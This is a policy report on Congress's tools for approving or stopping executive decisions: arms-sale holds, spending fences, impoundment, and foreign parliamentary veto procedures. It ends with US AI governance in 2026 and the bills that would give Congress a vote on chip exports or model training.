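Defenders of the present system argue that Congress influences arms sales mainly before any vote. The Congressional Research Service says more cautiously that opposition in Congress has affected the timing and contents of some sales and may have dissuaded Presidents from proposing others.

Pressure from Congress has stopped or delayed arms sales even when formal disapproval failed. Reagan gave up the Stinger missiles in 1986 although his veto survived. In 2016 the Senate voted 71 to 24 to set aside a resolution against selling F-16 fighters to Pakistan, but the sale collapsed anyway. Members had objected to Pakistan's using American military aid to pay for the aircraft, so the State Department told it to use its own money, and the offer expired. The holds on the Gulf sales achieved more than any vote in Congress, keeping guided bombs from the coalition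 for months, and in some cases for more than a year, while it was bombing Yemen.

These successes depended on conditions that were absent in 2019. Reagan faced a Senate one vote short of overriding him, and Pakistan wanted money that Congress controlled. Saudi Arabia and the UAE could pay for their own weapons, and the opposition in 2019 was never close to the two thirds needed to override a veto. Pompeo could therefore ignore 15 holds at once without much risk of losing the sales.

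Holds also apply only to sales that Congress is told about. Between January 2017 and the review in late 2019, the State Department approved 4,221 transfers to Saudi Arabia and the UAE that were too small to require notice, worth about $11.2 billion, more than the emergency package. Some contained components for guided bombs. In 2018 and 2019, a senior official told the Secretary of State that the department would approve more such transfers despite the holds on larger sales of similar items. This was legal, and the department told the State Department Office of Inspector General that it had never matched its approvals to "informal, non-binding" holds.

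In July 2026, supporters of a bill to make human rights a core consideration in arms sales argued that the existing process had failed to improve buyers' conduct. *Values in Arms Export Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Murray's office, also accused the executive of bypassing Congress too often. The 2019 record supports the second complaint better than the first, because the holds restricted what the coalition could buy as long as the State Department respected them. They gave members real influence over ordinary sales but did not stop a sale that the President was determined to complete.

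## Can conditions on spending replace the legislative veto?

Conditions on spending can replace the legislative veto for a programme that needs new money from Congress. The executive may spend only money that Congress has provided by law, so the programme stops if Congress does nothing. In 1985 Congress required Ronald Reagan to win four votes before he could buy 21 MX nuclear missiles. A month later the House refused him money for rebels in Nicaragua, but his officials had already been in contact with foreign donors.

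### Why inaction stops a programme

Under the Appropriations Clause, money can leave the Treasury only if a law has appropriated it. An appropriation lets an agency spend a stated sum for a stated purpose, usually within a fixed time. Because an appropriation must pass both houses, opponents of a new programme can block it in either one, whereas opponents of an arms sale or a tariff usually need a two-thirds majority in both.

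The Antideficiency Act makes officials personally responsible for obeying the clause. It forbids them to spend more than Congress has appropriated, or to sign contracts before Congress has provided the money. Officials who break this rule can lose their jobs, and a knowing and wilful violation is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000 and up to two years in prison.

The Justice Department appears never to have prosecuted anyone under the act. It also answers to the President, so the threat of prosecution is weakest when he has ordered the spending himself. But a later administration could bring charges within five years, unless he had pardoned the officials involved. That risk gives a cautious budget officer a reason to refuse to sign.

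### What releases the money

Congress can ban a use of money outright. It can also fence the money, which means appropriating it but barring its use until some condition holds. The legal force of a fence depends on who can lift it:

| Restriction | What lifts it | Valid after *Chadha*? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | A new law, or the end of the period it covers | Yes | Building naval ships in foreign shipyards, 1982 |
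| Fence released by law | A joint resolution or bill | Yes | 21 MX missiles, 1984 |
| Fence released by certification | An official's statement that a condition holds | Yes | A Marine Corps rocket launcher, 1982 |
| Fence released by committees | The committees' approval | No | Charges for a shared departmental fund, 2026 |

A certification requirement does not give Congress a vote. In *Public Law 97-377* (1982), Congress held back $6,779,000 for a rocket launcher until the Secretary of Defense certified that the launcher had met all its requirements and that no other weapon would do. The certifying official usually wants to spend the money, so the requirement mainly commits the official to a claim that Congress can check later. After *Bowsher*, Congress could not solve this problem by giving the decision to an officer it controls.

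Agencies often comply with committee-approval requirements that don't legally bind them, to protect next year's budget. But the President legally needs Congress's agreement only when a law bans the spending outright or withholds the funds until another law releases them.

### The votes on the MX missile

The MX was a land-based missile with ten nuclear warheads. Its supporters had spent years looking for a way to base it so that it would survive a Soviet attack. In November 1982 Reagan proposed putting the missiles in closely spaced silos. On 7 December the House voted 245 to 176 to delete all $988 million for the missile from a defence bill, according to Voteview (1982), a database of congressional votes.

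Two weeks later Congress fenced the funds instead. Public Law 97-377 barred the Air Force from beginning full-scale engineering work on a basing system, or flying the missile for the first time, until both houses had approved by concurrent resolution. Reagan first had to send Congress a report comparing his plan with other basing systems and other missiles, including their cost and effect on arms control. Fast-track rules then guaranteed him a vote. They fixed the wording of the resolution, took it away from a committee that had not reported it after 45 days, and barred amendments.

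In May 1983 the House approved the resolution by 239 to 186 and the Senate by 59 to 39. The resolution released $625 million, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital newspaper archive. By then Reagan had changed his plan and intended to put 100 missiles in existing silos.

The Supreme Court decided *Chadha* a month later, so a concurrent resolution could no longer lift a restriction on spending. If the money had still been restricted, a court might have had to decide whether the restriction had ended or become permanent.

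Congress changed the form when it fenced the next batch. *Public Law 98-525* (1984) let the Air Force use $2.5 billion for the MX in fiscal year 1985. It could spend $1 billion on deploying the first 21 missiles, spare parts, advance purchases of materials and keeping the contractors in business. It could not use the other $1.5 billion to buy 21 more missiles unless Reagan submitted a new report after 1 March 1985 and Congress then enacted two joint resolutions. One approved the spending under the authorisation law, which sets policy for the programme, and the other under the appropriation. Each house therefore voted twice:

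| Date in 1985 | Chamber | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Senate | 55 | 45 |
| 20 March | Senate | 55 | 45 |
| 26 March | House | 219 | 213 |
| 28 March | House | 217 | 210 |

The Los Angeles Times article *President Signs MX Funding Resolutions* reported that Reagan signed both resolutions releasing money for the MX missile. Requiring such a resolution before the money could be spent was lawful, and it gave Congress about as much control as the legislative veto had, since a President who has asked for money will sign the resolution that releases it.

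The House votes were close. If three supporters had changed sides on 26 March, the resolution would have failed on a tie. Under a disapproval procedure, the same 213 opponents would have been far short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

Reagan worked hard for his majority. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes MX Funding, 219-213*, House Speaker Tip O'Neill thought the day before the vote that his side had 216 votes. Arms talks with the Soviet Union had just opened in Geneva, and Reagan brought his chief negotiator home to tell members that rejecting the missile would damage the talks. O'Neill said the trip won over half a dozen Democrats. He also complained that the administration could decide where to spend $99 billion in discretionary funds, which gave it something to offer undecided members. The approval requirement forced the President to bargain, but he could choose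 a time when refusal looked dangerous.

The next annual budget limited the programme more than the fence had. Reagan wanted 48 more missiles for 1986. In May 1985, the Senate voted 78 to 20 to cap deployment at 50, half the number he had planned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Did Senate Vote Deal Fatal Blow to Future of MX?* (1985). Time's *Half Full* reported that the Defense Department reduced its request to 21 missiles and then settled for 12.

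### The refusal to fund the Contras

Congress restricted aid to the Contras, the Nicaraguan rebels, in a series of clauses known as the Boland Amendments after Representative Edward Boland. A memorandum in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* file describes how the wording changed. The first version, passed in December 1982, barred the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Department from using "funds provided by this Act" for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. Senator Chris Dodd warned that there were many ways around it. In April 1983, Reagan said his only aim was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador.

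The October 1984 version closed some of these gaps. It covered all funds "available to" the CIA, the Defense Department or any other agency involved in intelligence, including money left over from earlier laws. It also banned spending that would have the effect of directly or indirectly supporting military operations in Nicaragua, whatever the purpose of the spending.

Reagan asked Congress to release $14 million under the same law. On 23 April 1985 the Senate approved the joint resolution by 53 votes to 46, but the House rejected it by 248 to 180, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Approves but House Rejects Funds for Contras* (1985). An hour before the Senate vote, Reagan had promised to reopen talks with Nicaragua and to spend the money only on supplies such as food and medicine. The concession helped him in the Senate, but the House's rejection was enough to stop the money, as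 it would have been under a one-house veto. The next day the House rejected a separate plan for $14 million in humanitarian aid by 215 votes to 213.

The refusal did not last. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that in June the House voted 248 to 184 for aid and defeated an attempt to continue Boland's ban on military support. Congress provided $27 million in humanitarian aid that August and $100 million in October 1986, most of it not restricted to humanitarian purposes.

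In 1987 the House tried to recover some control by voting 230 to 196 to withhold the last $40 million until the administration had accounted for earlier payments, some of which had reportedly vanished. The Los Angeles Times noted that Reagan had enough support to sustain a veto. His opponents now needed a new law to stop the money, whereas in 1985 Reagan had needed one to get it. Paying in instalments helps Congress keep control only if each instalment needs its own vote.

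### Money from other sources

The Boland Amendments restricted the use of government funds, and a memorandum in the Reagan Library stresses that they did not restrict conduct. The memorandum lists meetings with Saudi Arabia in May 1984 and February 1985, briefings for private donors, and a contribution from Brunei in 1986. Congressional investigators later found that Saudi Arabia had given the Contras $32 million.

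Parts of the administration also disagreed about which officials the 1984 ban covered. Oliver North, who organised much of the support, worked for the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the President. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the ban applied to the NSC's staff, because an executive order made the council the highest body responsible for foreign intelligence. The Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House panel, thought the staff were not covered, partly because they only coordinated other agencies' work. But the board accepted that the ban might apply to North himself, because the Defense Department paid his salary. Boland had said that the ban included salaries and support costs.

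Congress can forbid officials to help with a project even when a company or foreign government pays for it. Congress does not control the donor's money, but officials who help draw federal salaries and use federal buildings and equipment.

Private gifts to the government itself are easier to control. Officials must normally deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, and they need an appropriation to spend it. But some statutes let agencies keep gifts. When much of the government lacked appropriations in October 2025, the Defense Department accepted a private donation of $130 million towards military pay. It also paid troops with about $8 billion of research money left from the previous year, although critics doubted that this was lawful.

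Congress often creates such reserves deliberately, because large projects take years. Its 1982 defence law left some shipbuilding money available until September 1987 and let the Secretary of Defense move money between accounts for advanced research. An agency with that much flexibility can keep a programme running long after Congress stops funding it, unless Congress also bars the agency from using old balances and transfers for that programme.

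### Can the President ignore a condition?

Presidents generally accept that they need appropriations, but they have claimed that some spending conditions invade their constitutional powers. In April 2011 Congress barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from using its funds for bilateral cooperation with China unless a later law specifically authorised it. The next month, the office spent about $3,500 on meetings with Chinese officials.

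In September 2011 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended the spending by the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It argued that the President decides how to conduct diplomacy and whom to send, and that Congress may not use a spending condition to control what it could not command directly. GAO concluded in October that the science office had broken the law, including the Antideficiency Act. Congress then cut the science office's budget by about a third for the following year.

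The Justice Department's general principle is sound. In *United States v. Lovett* (1946), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that stopped the pay of three named officials, because it punished them without a trial. Attorney General Mitchell's 1933 example of a military commander chosen by Congress also supports the principle.

It is harder to say which powers belong to the President alone. His claim to exclusive power is strongest when a condition dictates what a diplomat may discuss or how a commander fights. It is much weaker when Congress declines to buy something, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and provide a navy. Reagan sought four votes on the MX missile even though he considered it vital to national security. Describing an AGI project as part of his military command would not give a President the money to build its data centres.

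### The cost of refusing

Congress usually attaches spending conditions to large bills that keep the government running. This helps Congress impose a condition, because a President who vetoes the bill also loses the money for everything else it funds. But the President can use the same pressure to have a condition removed, and members who insist on keeping it may take the blame for a shutdown.

A fence lets Congress vote on a programme separately from the large spending bill. In March 1985, members could vote against the MX without cutting off soldiers' pay. However, the next spending bill can remove the fence, and each year of work makes a programme harder to stop. The GAO estimated that the government had spent $12.5 billion of a projected $26.3 billion on the MX by the 1985 votes. Congress had made the programme harder to stop by leaving $1 billion outside the fence, partly to buy materials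 and support the contractors while it decided.

### Congress can stop spending but may struggle to compel it

An appropriation allows the executive to spend, but in practice it may not force a President to do so. On 28 August 2025 Donald Trump asked Congress to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act limits the withholding of money during such a request to 45 days, but the authority to spend much of this money would end sooner, on 30 September. If Congress did nothing, that money would expire without a vote to cancel it. GAO considers this tactic illegal.

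A federal judge ordered the administration to spend the money, but on 26 September the Supreme Court suspended the order for about $4 billion of it. In a preliminary ruling, the Court found that the government had made a sufficient case that the act prevents aid groups from suing over such matters. The act lets the Comptroller General sue, but he did not before the money expired.

The Court did not finally decide whether the President could withhold the money, but the episode shows that Congress has less control over activities it wants than over those it opposes. For example, Congress could refuse to pay for an AI system's training, but it could not be sure that a hostile President would spend the money it provided for safety inspectors. A statute that depends on the inspectors' work should therefore bar the training until they have reported, so that withholding their budget also stops the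 project.

### How much depends on who pays

If Congress funds an entire programme, it can create something much like an approval procedure by barring officials from spending the money until a joint resolution releases it. Officials who spend it without that resolution risk losing their jobs and possibly prosecution. To be effective, the restriction has to cover all funds available to the project, including old balances, transfers and gifts. Congress could apply such a restriction to the money for an AGI project's computing power.

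If a company shares the cost of a project with the government, Congress can withhold the federal contribution and forbid officials to help. Whether the project stops depends on how much of that support the company can replace. It might raise more money from investors, but it would find it harder to replace classified data, federal land or a government contract that was its main source of income.

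A spending condition does not bind a company if Congress pays for none of its work and the company needs no government help. Congress would have to regulate the company directly, by passing a law that forbids the activity unless the company has permission.

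## How do parliaments elsewhere approve or annul executive decisions?

Britain, Australia, the European Union and Germany let a legislative chamber stop certain executive decisions by its own vote, which Congress has not been able to do since *Chadha*. The chambers rarely use this power. Between 1950 and 2016, the two houses of the British Parliament rejected about one statutory instrument in 10,000, mainly because the government usually controls the House of Commons. Australian ministers cannot avoid a vote as easily, because a regulation lapses if the chamber leaves a motion against it unresolved.

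### Why a one-house vote is lawful there

The House's vote against Chadha was invalid because it bypassed the Senate and the President. A parliamentary system has no separately elected president with a veto. Ministers hold office only while they keep the support of the main chamber, and the monarch's assent to a British Act is a formality. UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process* explains that an Act giving ministers a power also sets the procedure for checking it, or provides for none. The Act can give the vote to both houses, to either house, or to the Commons alone.

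The legal basis varies. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so nobody can challenge the vote as unconstitutional. Australia has a written constitution, but its Parliament has let either house disallow regulations since 1904. The EU's treaties expressly allow its legislators to reserve a right to object. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the constitution itself requires parliament's consent to armed deployments.

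### Britain's procedures and their clocks

British ministers make most detailed rules through statutory instruments, which have the force of law. About three quarters of those laid before Parliament follow the "made negative" procedure, according to *End-of-session SI debate spree highlights shortcomings of scrutiny process* (Fox and Fowler, 2021), an analysis for the Hansard Society. Under this procedure, the minister signs the instrument into law and lays it before Parliament, and by convention it takes effect at least 21 days later. Either house can annul it within 40 days, not counting long adjournments or the gaps between sessions, and the government must then revoke it.

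Under the draft affirmative procedure, the minister cannot sign an instrument until Parliament has approved the draft. If nobody votes, it never becomes law.

The made affirmative procedure is for urgent cases. The instrument can take effect at once but lapses unless Parliament approves it, usually within 28 or 40 days, according to w4mp's *Legislation*, a guide for MPs' staff. Ministers used this procedure for the Covid-19 lockdown rules of 2020, so the public had to obey them for weeks before MPs voted.

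Some powers have stronger checks. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a minister can amend a statute that conflicts with human rights, but must ordinarily publish a proposal for 60 days, respond to comments, and lay a draft for another 60 days before both houses vote. For orders that cut regulatory burdens, a committee can recommend that its house stop considering the draft, which blocks it unless the house overrules the committee.

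The UK Parliament can almost never amend an instrument. A government report noted a "natural reluctance" to reject a whole instrument when most of it causes no concern.

### How often British instruments fail

*The dangers of delegated legislation*, from Hodder Education Magazines, reports a 2016 lecture in which Lord Judge, a former head of the judiciary, said that one or other house of the UK Parliament had rejected 17 of 170,000 instruments since 1950. The Lords rejected six of these, all since 1968.

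The Commons has annulled six negative instruments since 1946, according to Fox and Fowler. Four of the votes were in 1951, when governments had very small majorities, and the last was in 1979, on an order about paraffin prices.

A government with a majority can usually win a vote on a negative instrument, but it often avoids holding one. An opponent has to put down a motion, called a prayer, and ministers decide whether the Commons will have time to debate it. In the 2019–21 session, ministers laid more than 800 made negative instruments and members sought debates on 13. The Commons debated eight, five of them after the 40 days had run out. Keir Starmer, then Leader of the Opposition, put down prayers against eleven instruments, and the government did not allow time to debate four of them.

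A debate held after the 40 days may have no legal effect, because members can then vote only that an instrument should be "revoked", and Fox and Fowler point out that nobody has tested whether ministers must comply. They argue that Parliament cannot have intended a right it created by statute to depend on whether ministers schedule a debate.

The government has less control over the timetable in the unelected House of Lords and usually has no majority there. The Lords also has more formal power over instruments than over bills. The Commons can eventually pass most bills without the Lords' consent, but an instrument that needs the approval of both houses fails if the Lords refuses it.

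The Lords has used this power cautiously. Hansard (2002), the official record, lists three rejections by then: an order on sanctions against Southern Rhodesia in 1968 and two instruments on London elections in 2000. The government laid a nearly identical Rhodesia order a month after the 1968 defeat, and the Lords let it through. Peers now often pass motions of regret, which the Institute for Government describes as a way to express concern without invalidating the legislation.

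The dispute over tax credits in 2015 tested this restraint. The Commons had approved a government instrument to cut these payments, which went mostly to low-paid workers and families. In October the Lords defeated a motion to reject the instrument outright, then voted to delay their decision until the government had offered help to those who would lose money and responded to an analysis of the cuts. The Chancellor, George Osborne, abandoned the cuts the following month.

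Lord Judge counted this as a rejection, although the Lords had formally only postponed its decision. Ministers objected that an unelected house had blocked a financial measure. The government asked Lord Strathclyde, a former Conservative leader of the Lords, to review the house's powers. His *Strathclyde Review* (2015) recommended letting the Commons override a defeat in the Lords by voting a second time. The next government chose not to legislate, so the Lords kept its veto.

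### Why delay hurts ministers in Australia

Australia's procedure has three clocks, all measured in sitting days, when the chamber actually meets. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 13* sets them out:

1. The government must table an instrument in each house within six sitting days of registering it, or the instrument ceases to have effect.
2. A member of either house then has 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow it.
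3. The chamber has another 15 sitting days to deal with the motion. If it neither votes nor allows the member to withdraw the motion, the instrument lapses.

In Britain, an instrument stays in force if the government does not make time to debate a motion to annul it. In Australia, the instrument would be annulled, so a government that wants to keep it has to schedule a vote and win, or persuade the member who proposed the motion to withdraw it.

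Australian ministers often cannot count on winning in the Senate. *The Senate* (2017), by the lobbying firm Hawker Britton, describes the Senate that sat from July 2014, in which the governing Coalition had 33 of the 76 seats. If Labor and the Greens opposed it, the Coalition needed six of the other eight senators to pass a bill, but only five to defeat a disallowance motion, because a tied motion fails. Each of those senators could ask for something in return for a vote.

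Most disallowance motions end without a vote. Parliament of Australia's *Disallowance motions* shows that in 2003 senators withdrew 24 notices, while the Senate agreed to four motions and defeated six, with three still pending. The totals do not show how many of the 24 notices were withdrawn after a concession. The Senate's scrutiny committee often gives notice so that it can still seek disallowance while it waits for a minister to answer questions, and withdraws the notice if the answer is satisfactory. But the minister has a reason to answer, since the instrument will lapse if the notice stays in place.

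A government could get around disallowance by making the same rule again, as a Labor government did repeatedly in 1931 with regulations on dock workers. Under the present law, a government must wait six months before remaking an instrument that is the same in substance, unless the house that disallowed it agrees. The American ban on reissuing a disapproved rule has no time limit, and only a new law can lift it.

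### Objections in the European Union

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add to or amend the less essential parts of a law through delegated acts if the law gives it that power. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, can each block a delegated act. They had no such veto until 2006, according to LSE's *A dearth of legislative vetoes* (2016), and the Lisbon treaty created the present system in 2009.

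Each law sets its own period for objections, often two or three months, which either institution can usually extend. If either objects in time, the act does not enter into force. If both say early that they will not object, it can take effect sooner. The treaty also lets a law give either institution the power to revoke the delegation, as some wartime American statutes allowed Congress to do by concurrent resolution.

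The European Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object to a delegated act, so an absence is in effect a vote for the Commission. The Parliament reported that it had objected to ten delegated acts by the end of its 2014–19 term. By mid-2024 the total was 16 out of about 1,700, or just under 1 percent. In one case, members objected that a new rule on barring fishing operators from subsidies was harsher than the old one, according to Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's votes.

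The Council usually states in a short note that it does not intend to object, as it did in February 2026 on farm-subsidy administration (Council of the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1172*, 2026).

The European Parliament has no veto over implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for carrying out a law. It can declare that one exceeds the Commission's powers, but the declaration does not bind the Commission. The Parliament and the Council therefore argue over whether a new power should be exercised through implementing acts, much as Congress and its advisers argue over what counts as a rule. The Parliament's influence over a future decision can depend on how the power was classified when the original law was drafted.

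### German consent to armed deployments

The German government may not send armed forces on an operation abroad without the consent of the Bundestag, the elected chamber. A statute of March 2005, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2005), the federal law gazette, requires the government to state in its request the mission, area, legal basis, maximum number of troops, capabilities, planned length and cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it.

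Small operations have a quicker procedure. The government sends the request to all members, and the Bundestag's consent is automatic unless a parliamentary group or 5 percent of members ask for a debate within seven days. Scouting parties that carry weapons only for self-defence usually qualify for this procedure.

In an emergency the German government can send troops before the Bundestag consents. It must inform the Bundestag before and during the operation and ask for consent without delay. If the Bundestag refuses, the operation must end. The same rule covers rescues in which a public debate would endanger the people the troops are trying to save.

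The Bundestag can also withdraw its consent during an operation, although only the government can propose a deployment, according to teaching notes from the University of Göttingen.

The Bundestag's powers over military deployments have limits. Planning and preparation need no consent, so the Bundestag might not vote until soldiers are ready to leave and allies expect them. A later vote also cannot affect an operation that has finished. German forces evacuated civilians from Libya in February 2011, and the government never asked for the Bundestag's consent. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the government did not have to ask, because the mission had ended before the Bundestag could consider it.

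The Bundestag appears never to have refused a government's request to deploy troops abroad. In November 2001, some members of Gerhard Schröder's coalition opposed sending troops to support the American campaign after the September 11 attacks. Schröder combined the decision with a vote of confidence, so they could block the deployment only by bringing down their own chancellor. He won with two votes more than he needed.

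### Comparing the defeat rates

| Procedure | If nobody votes | Clock | Who can stop it | Amendments | Known defeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK negative | Stays in force | 40 days | Either house | No | Six in the Commons since 1946; the Lords' last in 2000 |
| UK draft affirmative | Never takes effect | None | Usually either house | Almost never | Rare; about 0.01% of all instruments, 1950–2016 |
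| UK made affirmative | Lapses | Usually 28 or 40 days | Usually either house | Almost never | Included in the 0.01% |
| Australian disallowance | Stays in force if nobody gives notice; lapses if a motion is unresolved | 15 sitting days for notice, then 15 more | Either house | Can remove a provision | Senate agreed to 4 motions in 2003 |
| EU delegated acts | Takes effect | Often two or three months, extendable | Parliament or Council | No | Parliament: 16 of about 1,700 by mid-2024 |
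| German deployments | Cannot begin, except small or urgent ones | None; seven days for small operations | Bundestag | No | None known |

The rates are not strictly comparable because Britain's total includes thousands of routine instruments, while the Australian figure counts motions that a senator had already decided to bring. None of the rates includes proposals that ministers withdrew or softened to avoid a defeat.

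Government majorities are much of the reason parliaments rarely defeat executive decisions they have the power to block, but the EU figures suggest another cause. The Commission does not command a majority in the European Parliament, where no political group has one, yet the Parliament objects to fewer than one act in a hundred. Most delegated decisions are probably too technical or too widely accepted to provoke opposition. The rule for what happens if parliament does not act also matters less when the government controls the vote. British ministers almost never lose under the affirmative procedure, even though a measure fails without Parliament's approval, because they can schedule the vote and win it.

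### What Congress could borrow

Congress can copy other countries' rules that give legislative inaction an automatic consequence if it writes them into the original statute. For example, the statute could provide that an emergency decision expires after 30 days unless Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This would combine Britain's made affirmative procedure with Germany's rule for urgent cases. Like a fixed waiting period, this expiry date would not be a legislative veto.

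Under such a rule, Pompeo could still have declared an emergency in 2019 and approved the arms sales at once, but the administration would then have needed Congress's approval to continue them. The Senate, which had opposed the sales, would probably have refused before most of the weapons arrived.

Congress cannot copy the Australian rule as it stands. Under that rule, once a single member gives notice, one chamber can annul an instrument by voting or by doing nothing. The German quick route has a similar problem, because an objection from 5 percent of members replaces automatic consent with a required vote. In the United States, either arrangement would let some members change the legal effect of an executive decision without passing a law. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring approval for every decision of a given kind, including uncontroversial ones.

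The Bundestag's power to withdraw consent has the same difficulty, so Congress would have to rely on approvals that expire.

If Congress required its own approval for executive decisions, the British record would be a poor guide to how often it would refuse. A member of Parliament from the governing party who votes against a minister may damage their own party's government, whereas a President stays in office after losing a vote in Congress, where the other party may control one or both chambers. The Australian Senate is a closer comparison because a government can lose a vote there and remain in power. Australian ministers often have to bargain for votes, as Reagan did over the MX missile.

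## Who decides on advanced AI now, and which bills would give Congress a vote?

In the United States, companies decide whether to train and release advanced AI models, and Congress has no vote on those decisions. The Trump administration has no general power to license models, but in June 2026 it forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to limit a release. Two of the main AI bills in the Congress that ends in January 2027 would let Congress vote on individual executive decisions, but both cover chip exports, not training or release. Most of the others leave each decision to an agency.

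### Voluntary rules and their exceptions

On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They need no permission to train a model.

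One clause provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot use that section to require a licence, but they could still require one if another law allows it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration agreed to a general release in July.

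*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without clear authority from Congress and contradict the June order. Given how narrow the clause is, the contradiction seems more political than legal. The broader point about licensing is convincing, though, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its product will find it hard to refuse the government's next request.

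The administration finished the detailed framework for voluntary testing in August but kept it secret, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Several senators wrote to ask for information about it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside evaluator and make a board committee responsible for the results.

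Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that it is not legally enforceable. The signatories left open the possibility that Congress or an agency might later make its terms binding.

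### Is there a national AGI project?

In a national AGI project, the government would build AI that can match people across most cognitive work, or direct companies to build it. The government has announced no such project.

Official definitions do not settle which systems would count. The June order covers models based on their hacking ability, so a model that matched people at most other work could still fall outside it. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. If a statute gave Congress a vote on AGI but let the executive define it, the executive could avoid the vote by defining AGI narrowly.

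In section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, whose work includes studying how AI might develop into AGI and proposing policy for it. The committee can advise the Pentagon but cannot approve or stop a training run. Section 1533 created a separate team to write standards for the AI models the Pentagon develops or buys. According to WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025), that team has until June 2027 to finish its standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use.

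Government funding would be a larger step. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. A national AGI project would need such facilities, but data centres have many uses, so the request does not show that the government intends to build AGI.

The administration asked for the money through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the Senate filibuster. The Pentagon argued that this would make large one-time investments easier. House appropriators called the wider funding plan "risky and uncoordinated" and wanted recurring purchases to go through the annual spending bills. Congress would also lose some control if it funded an AGI project for several years at once, because it would give up its yearly chance to refuse the money.

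### How the bills divide the decision

The bills differ in what they regulate, who decides each case, and what happens if Congress does nothing after enacting them.

| Bill | Trigger | Who decides each case | If Congress then does nothing | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced (H.R. 6875) | Export of advanced chips to China and other named countries | Commerce Department | The department can issue the licence after 30 days | Can enact a disapproval |
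| H.R. 5022 | Shipment of chips to China | Congress and the President, by law | The shipment cannot go | Must enact an approval each time |
| Data-centre moratorium bills (S. 4214, H.R. 9442) | Data-centre construction | Nobody while the moratorium lasts | The moratorium continues | Must enact safeguards to end it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | Training that uses more than 10^25 operations | A new department | The department decides | No vote on each training run |
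| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Development of the most capable models | Commerce secretary | Development continues unless the secretary restricts it | No vote on each restriction |

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to regulating the decision to build AGI. Its threshold is 10^25 calculations performed in training a model. An inspector can estimate that number before training starts, but estimating a model's abilities in advance is much harder. However, developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold could miss a dangerous model. Under the bill, a company that wanted to go ahead would have to persuade the new department, not Congress.

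The moratorium bills make caution the default, since construction could not resume until Congress enacted safeguards. Either house could therefore prolong the pause by not passing them. Congress would decide once for the whole industry, and after the safeguards became law it would have no further vote on any particular data centre or on the models trained there.

Other proposals would inform Congress without giving it a vote. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it received a report of a serious incident, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The same article describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would require transparency, independent audits and security testing.

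An agency has practical advantages. Its staff can study classified test results and respond within days, which matters because a developer may release several models a year. But the commerce secretary and the head of a new department would both ordinarily answer to the President. If he wanted a model built, his appointee would decide whether to restrict it, and members of Congress who disagreed with the decision would need a law to overrule it.

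The Center for American Progress also worries about the opposite case, in which a President blocks a model to punish its developer. It accepts that the President may need temporary power to restrict models, but wants disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to override him. He could veto an override, so Congress would have more control if each restriction soon expired unless Congress approved it.

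### The vote on chip exports

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* to control exports of chips used to train AI. The committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* lists the countries covered as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The Commerce Department would notify Congress of a proposed export licence and wait 30 days, during which Congress could block the licence by joint resolution.

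Mast copied this procedure from the one for arms sales. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, presented the similarity as a strength because Congress has long reviewed transfers of sensitive military technology. The group also wanted the department to certify that exports would not leave American customers short of chips.

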